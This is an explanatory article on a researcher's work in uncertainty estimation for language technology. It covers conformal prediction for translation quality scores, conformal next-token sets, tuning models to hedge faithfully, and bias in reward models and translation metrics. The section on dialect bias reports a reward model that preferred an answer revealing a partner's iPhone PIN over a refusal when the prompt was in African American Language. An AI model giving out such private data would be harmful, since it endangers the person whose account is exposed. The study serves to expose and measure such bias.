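The guarantee applies to average coverage, so high coverage for some translations can offset low coverage for others. With Monte Carlo dropout, all seven language pairs out of English had coverage between 95% and 98%, while all nine pairs into English fell below the 90% target, with Tamil–English lowest at 81%. A company that translates only from Tamil into English would see nearly twice the intended 10% miss rate.

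The solution is to split the calibration set by language pair and compute a separate threshold for each. This raises the threshold where the intervals were too narrow and lowers it where they were too wide. Coverage with dropout was then between 89% and 92% for every pair. In conformal prediction, this is called equalised coverage, and it works for any grouping that the user can also apply to new translations.

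Its main drawback is the number of human ratings it needs. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Campos, Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, suggests around 1,000 items as a reasonable calibration set, which would mean 16,000 ratings for 16 language pairs. With smaller sets, the guarantee still holds on average, but the true coverage depends more on which items happen to be sampled. Coverage typically varies by about one percentage point between samples of 1,000 items, and by nearly four points if the 1,000 items are split among 16 pairs, leaving about 62 for each.

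Coverage is harder to even out across quality levels than across languages. Among translations that people rated below −1.5, coverage with dropout was under 50%, although overall coverage was 90%. In the preprint, Zerva and Martins grouped the calibration items by human rating. New translations have no human rating, so the two researchers assigned them to groups using COMET's predicted score. Coverage of the worst translations improved but stayed far below 90%, probably because COMET's errors put many of them in the wrong group.

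The 2024 version instead groups translations by predicted quality, which is known for every translation. The guarantee then holds within each group, but the groups are based on COMET's predictions rather than actual quality. A terrible translation with a high score is still grouped with the good ones, and this is the error an editor most needs to catch. Splitting by predicted uncertainty worked well because the user knows the group in advance, and splitting by predicted quality should work well for the same reason. Campos and colleagues explain that coverage can't be guaranteed for each individual input without further assumptions.

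More recent work tries to avoid fixed groups. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, found the same problem in answers from language models, where a single threshold gave too much coverage for questions about inventions and too little for questions about landmarks. They trained a small network to predict a threshold from the question, divided the scores by this prediction and calibrated as usual. Coverage became more even, and the average guarantee still held. The division plays a similar role to $\delta(x)$ in the translation papers, so the idea might carry over, though they didn't test it on translation. The method also needs additional labelled data to train the network, so it doesn't remove the cost of ratings.

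### When new translations differ from the calibration data

Zerva and Martins drew their calibration and test items at random from the same pool, so the items were exchangeable, as the method assumes. Their results therefore confirm that the method works when this assumption holds, but they don't show that it would work for a company that calibrates on news and then translates contracts.

In *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, Giovannotti (2023) independently worked on the same problem and tested the assumption. The study covers quality estimation for six language pairs from WMT 2020, using a form of conformal prediction that produces a whole probability distribution for the rating. The method estimates how difficult a translation is from its distance to similar examples. Giovannotti averaged its results over three random shuffles of the data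 and also ran it on the original split into training, validation and test sets. In the original Estonian–English split, for instance, the training and test ratings were visibly different.

On shuffled data, the conformal method's calibration error was between 1.1% and 2.1%, lower than a fixed-variance baseline's for all six language pairs. On the original splits, its error rose to between 1.6% and 4.0%, and it beat the baseline for only three pairs. These splits come from a single benchmark, mostly of Wikipedia sentences, so a change of subject or text type could well raise the error further. Even on shuffled data, the method was no better than the baseline at identifying the worst tenth of translations. The intervals were again wide. For Estonian–English, a 90% interval covered on average about 55 points of the 100-point rating scale.

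A weaker guarantee is available without exchangeability. Campos and colleagues describe a result by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, who give each calibration item a weight and prove that

$$P\big(y \text{ lies in the interval}\big) \ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\, d_{TV}(Z,Z^i).$$

Here $Z$ is the calibration data followed by the new item, $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new item and calibration item $i$ swapped, and $\tilde w_i$ is the normalised weight of calibration item $i$. The distance $d_{TV}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the swap changes the sequence's distribution. If the weights are equal and every distance is 0.05, a 90% guarantee drops to about 85%. Giving more weight to calibration items that resemble the new text reduces this drop. Users rarely know the distances, so they can't tell how much of the guarantee is left.

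The 2026 method doesn't solve this problem. Rubashevskii and colleagues still assume exchangeable data, and they reshuffled their data before every run, so their results don't show how a learned threshold behaves on unfamiliar data. For translation, the safest check is still to collect human ratings on a sample of the new text and count how many fall inside the intervals.

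## Uncertainty and bias in text that models generate

Conformal prediction suits translation scores because each sentence gets one score and the order of the sentences doesn't matter. A model that generates text chooses hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each choice depends on the earlier ones. For example, a verb is likely after "the nurse", and a noun is likely after "the nurse left his". Shuffling the tokens would change their probabilities, so they aren't exchangeable and conformal prediction's standard guarantee doesn't apply.

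Weighted conformal prediction offers a way around this if there are calibration examples that resemble the current point in the text. In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024) search for such examples again at every token, without retraining the model. Dennis Ulmer led the work.

### Candidate sets for the next word

The method builds a set of candidate next tokens as follows:

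1. Before generating anything, it runs the model over calibration texts, supplying the correct earlier tokens at each position. It stores the model's hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far.
2. It also stores a non-conformity score for each position. To compute the score, it ranks the possible next tokens by probability and adds up the probabilities from the top down to the correct token.
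3. During generation, it finds the 100 stored states closest to the current state $z$ and gives each a weight that falls with distance:

$$w_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z_k\rVert^2}{\tau}\right), \qquad \tilde w_k = \frac{w_k}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

4. For a 90% target, the threshold $\hat q$ is the lowest value at which the neighbours with scores up to $\hat q$ have normalised weights $\tilde w_k$ adding up to at least 0.9.
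5. The candidate set contains the most probable tokens whose running total stays within $\hat q$, and the model picks its next token at random from this set, according to their probabilities.

If the threshold is 0.8 and the model gives "bag" 50%, "purse" 20% and "backpack" 10%, with every other token less likely, the set contains those three words. The setting $\tau$ controls how fast the weights fall with distance. The normalised weights can reach 0.9 only if the raw weights total at least 9. When the neighbours are too far away for that, no threshold is high enough and the set has to include the whole vocabulary.

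Ulmer and colleagues compared the method with nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a fixed total probability, and with an earlier conformal version that bases its thresholds on how spread out the model's probabilities are. The table shows results for the larger of two translation models and the larger of two English language models, with a 90% coverage target. "Worst group" is the lowest coverage among 75 groups of predictions sorted by set size.

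| Method | German–English coverage | Average share of vocabulary | Worst group | English text coverage | Average share of vocabulary | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 83.4% | 38% | 0% | 89.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Earlier conformal version | 99.9% | 99% | 34% | 99.1% | 88% | 95% |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.7% | 25% | 72% | 95.4% | 20% | 83% |

The earlier conformal version reaches its high coverage by including nearly everything in its sets. The nearest-neighbour method produces much smaller sets, and its coverage is more even than nucleus sampling's. On English text, however, nucleus sampling comes close to the target coverage with sets a quarter of the size. With the smaller translation model, the nearest-neighbour method's coverage fell to 83% for German–English.

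Ulmer and colleagues suggest that such sets could offer a translator options for the next word. The average set contains 25% of the translation model's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 entries, or about 32,000 options. Many sets are far smaller, but a translator would need a way to tell which ones are short enough to be worth reading.

The weighted guarantee is weaker than the standard one, and Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights from the data departs from the assumptions of its proof. The support for the method is therefore mainly empirical. In one encouraging test, they added random noise to the models' internal representations. The nearest-neighbour sets grew and kept coverage near the target, while nucleus sampling's sets hardly changed and its coverage on English text fell.

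Better coverage barely improved the generated text. On German–English with the smaller model, sampling from the new sets scored 27.65 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, against 27.63 for nucleus sampling. Beam search, which extends several promising partial translations in parallel, scored 28.53. The neighbour search also slows generation, so the method is more useful for measuring uncertainty than for improving translations.

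Zerva, António Farinhas, Ulmer and Martins extended the weighted approach to errors other than missing the correct answer. A user could, for example, limit the average share of relevant items that a system overlooks. In her slides for the Priberam seminar, Zerva says the error measure must have an upper limit and must move in only one direction as the sets grow.

### Teaching a model to hedge

A list of candidate tokens is of little use to someone who asked a model a question. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training models to put their uncertainty into words by using hedges. Bryan Eikema and Evgenia Ilia of the University of Amsterdam led the work, with Zerva as a co-author. She had earlier built software at Manchester to find hedges in other people's writing.

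The method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, aims to make a model's hedges match how consistently it answers. Eikema and colleagues call such hedges faithful. If a model names one director half of the time and other directors the rest, it shouldn't state any of the names as fact. Unlike calibration, faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

The training data come from the model itself, so nobody has to supply correct answers:

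1. The model answers each of 5,654 factual questions ten times. Eikema and colleagues sample from its unmodified probabilities, because always taking the likeliest answer would hide the variation.
2. A second model compares each answer with the other nine and checks for contradictions. Confidence is the share of the nine that do not contradict the answer.
3. A fixed table turns the confidence into one of nine hedges, from "impossible" to "certain". The table draws on psychological research into the probabilities that people associate with such words.
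4. Another language model works the hedge into the answer. A cheaper variant adds a sentence at the end, such as "It is possible."
5. Eikema and colleagues fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers.

Suppose the question is who directed a certain film, and the ten answers name three people:

| Answer | Times given | Other answers that agree | Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | 5 | 4 of 9 | 0.44 | possible |
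| Director B | 3 | 2 of 9 | 0.22 | unlikely |
| Director C | 2 | 1 of 9 | 0.11 | almost impossible |

All ten answers go into the training data, so the model should still name A about half of the time, now adding "possible", and give the other names as often as before.

To measure the result, Eikema and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how certain each answer sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared this rating $D$ with the answering model's confidence $C$, estimated from fresh samples. An answer with a single claim scores $1 - |D - C|$. They averaged the scores within each of ten confidence bands, then averaged the bands so that each counts equally. A model that always sounds certain scores nearly 1 in the top band and nearly 0 in the bottom one, for an overall average of about 0.5. Random hedging also scores about 0.5, so a score at that level means the hedges don't indicate how confident the model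 is.

The table gives faithfulness and accuracy for OLMo2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The model was trained only on questions from PopQA, so the other two sets test whether the effect of training carries over beyond PopQA.

| Version | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 (23.6% right) | 0.53 (44.7%) | 0.53 (66.1%) |
| Original, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 (24.9%) | 0.60 (48.0%) | 0.59 (69.2%) |
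| Tuned, hedge worked into the answer | 0.78 (21.9%) | 0.76 (41.4%) | 0.77 (65.7%) |
| Tuned, hedge added at the end | 0.73 (23.1%) | 0.74 (41.1%) | 0.74 (64.9%) |

Asking a model to hedge helps a little, and tuning it helps much more. Eikema and colleagues found that tuning lowers accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points relative to the original model. The loss reaches 6.9 points on Natural Questions when the tuned model is compared with the version asked to express uncertainty. Part of that gap may come from the marking, which counts an answer as right if the correct name appears anywhere in it, so a model that hedges by mentioning two candidates has two chances to be marked right.

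Tuning also worked on two smaller models, although adding the hedge at the end did no better than prompting on one of them. It took little compute, with 15 hours to generate the data and about 2.5 hours for each fine-tuning run on a single high-end graphics processor. About 10% of OLMo2 13B's PopQA answers became less faithful when the hedge was worked into the answer, often because the tuned model expressed too little confidence in an answer it gave consistently.

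### What a hedge tells the reader

A model that always gives the same wrong answer will learn to describe that answer as certain. Eikema and colleagues accept this because they leave correctness to earlier training and try only to show the uncertainty the model already has. A reader who takes "certain" to mean "reliable" could still be misled.

The scale also has a problem at its low end. If ten samples name ten different directors, each answer has a confidence of 0 and gets the hedge "impossible", even if one of them is right. The disagreement reflects the model's lack of information and is no evidence against any particular name, but "It is impossible that X directed the film" reads as a denial. "I don't know, but my best guess is X" would describe the situation better. The tuned OLMo2 13B used "impossible" in 34% of its PopQA answers and "almost impossible" in another 20%.

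Readers also interpret hedges differently. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected five confidence ratings for each of 10,000 hedged sentences. They kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average that careful raters gave for the same intended level of confidence. If everyone had rated like the careful group and the ratings followed a normal distribution, about two thirds would have passed, but only 12,762 of 50,000 did. Inattentive raters probably explain some of the gap.

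Models can also rank hedges differently from people. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that, for GPT-4o on science questions, "I think" had a mean probability of 0.71 and "almost certain" only 0.68.

Eikema and colleagues also tried a second list of hedges, which raised the faithfulness score slightly to 0.80. They gave GPT-5 examples from the new list before it rated the answers, so the test shows that a model can learn another vocabulary, but not that people would understand the new hedges as intended. A version that predicts a number instead of choosing words scored 0.81 on PopQA. An application could show that number or translate it into the phrases each user understands best.

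The tests also used short factual answers, at least 98% of which made a single claim. In a long answer, the system would have to separate the claims and then hedge each one without making the text unreadable. Eikema and colleagues left long answers, dialogue and summaries for later work.

### Reward models and African American Language

Agreement between samples can't reveal a bias that affects all of them. One possible source of such bias is the reward model. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

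Joel Mire and Zubin Trivadi Aysola of Carnegie Mellon University led *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which Zerva co-authored. The study tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. The researchers took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used rule-based software to convert all the text from mainstream English into African American Language. A reward model is accurate on a pair if it gives the preferred answer the higher score.

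All 17 models were less accurate on the converted text. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. One prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was in mainstream English, but scored an answer containing a PIN higher when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The models also favoured answers in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Training a chatbot on the models' scores would push it to reply in mainstream English whichever variety the user writes. It's less clear how the chatbot should reply instead. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used that variety than when it used standard English. They argue that speakers of African American Language should have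 a say in which variety chatbots use.

The main weakness is the software conversion. All 17 models preferred mainstream English on the converted text, but when Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, only six did. Nine preferred the African American Language version and two showed no significant difference. The human-written texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so reward models may handle them poorly for other reasons. But the conversion also produces some odd text, such as a request that the user "uploat" test results, and in an earlier evaluation, raters gave part of the software only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a penalty for strange spelling. Comparing the converted text with equally awkward mainstream English would help to separate that penalty from bias against African American Language.

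### Gender in translation scores

Translation metrics can favour one gender over another. In her slides, Zerva uses the sentence "the nurse left his bag on the floor", which a system translates into Portuguese using *enfermeira*, the word for a female nurse. That is an error because "his" shows that the nurse is a man. If the sentence doesn't reveal the nurse's gender, the masculine and feminine translations are equally valid, and a fair metric should score them about the same.

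*Watching the Watchers* (2024) exposed gender disparities in quality estimation. George Filandrianos, Zerva and three colleagues followed it in 2025 with GAMBIT+, a challenge set, or collection of test cases designed to expose a particular weakness. It tests quality estimation metrics for gender bias by comparing translations that differ in the gender of an occupation. *FairQE* (2026), which cites GAMBIT+, uses several cooperating AI agents to reduce this bias.

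Companies use these metrics to select translations, so a metric that gives slightly higher scores to translations with male doctors and female nurses would systematically pass that bias on to readers. Zerva suggests in her slides that calibrating each group separately, as she and Martins did for language pairs, could extend to attributes such as gender, race and age. This would give each group the right coverage but change only the width of the intervals, so the translation with the higher score would still rank first.

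### Uncertainty about fairness itself

The result of a fairness test can also be uncertain. Zerva co-authored *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026), which deals with whether a model's decision would change if a person had belonged to a different group. In a loan application, for example, gender may also have affected the applicant's occupation and income, so the test can't change only the recorded gender. It needs a causal graph, a diagram of which factors influence which others, and different plausible graphs can lead to different results.

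The method runs a program that infers causal graphs on many resampled versions of the data. If a share $p_m$ of the runs produces graph $m$, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log_2 p_m$$

measures how much the runs disagree. It is 0 if every run gives the same graph and 1 if the runs split evenly between two. The method then repeats the fairness test with each graph. If the results hardly vary, the choice of graph matters little, even when the entropy is high. If they vary a lot, an auditor should report a range. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the graph is right, however, because every run could miss the same unrecorded cause.

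### Current projects

Zerva leads a Google-funded grant called DICE-GeM (Deep, Interpretable, Confidence-aware and Ethical Generative Modelling). It began in July 2025, according to Ciência Vitae. She also supervises a doctorate on bias and uncertainty in multilingual text generation, which is shared between Instituto Superior Técnico and Carnegie Mellon and runs from September 2024 to August 2029. In November 2025 she co-organised the second UncertaiNLP workshop, held in China, on research that treats ambiguity as a normal part of language.

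OptiGov, a project on checking whether public bodies' documents comply with the law, was due to end on 31 January 2026. Alessandro Gianola of the Lisbon institute INESC-ID led it, and Zerva coordinated the work at Instituto de Telecomunicações. The team planned to use a language model to turn legal guidelines and technical specifications into structured statements, which a formal reasoning system would compare. The pilot concerned Portuguese rules on government computer systems. Formal reasoning can apply rules exactly but can't correct errors in how the language model extracted them, so the plan included uncertainty and factuality checks at the extraction stage. In January 2026 the team released the code, data and a technical report for the language-model component.

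### Her public case for uncertainty estimates

In her talks, Zerva argues mainly on practical grounds. In the abstract that Priberam published for her 2024 seminar, she writes that reliable confidence estimates become critical as language models take on more tasks. In her slides, she assumes that a more uncertain model is more likely to be wrong. If so, a system can use uncertainty to reject an output, ask a person to check it or choose which examples to learn from next. The slides do not cover AI risk, regulation or alignment.

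She also considers cases where uncertainty is high because several outputs are valid. The system could then ask for more information or show the user more than one option. One master's thesis she supervised, listed on Ciência Vitae, was about teaching language models to ask for clarification.

Zerva judges uncertainty methods by how well they perform, whether people can interpret them and whether they work with the access a user has. She favours conformal prediction on these grounds. She contrasts "I am 89% certain!" with "probably B" when discussing interpretation, and asks whether people share a notion of confidence.
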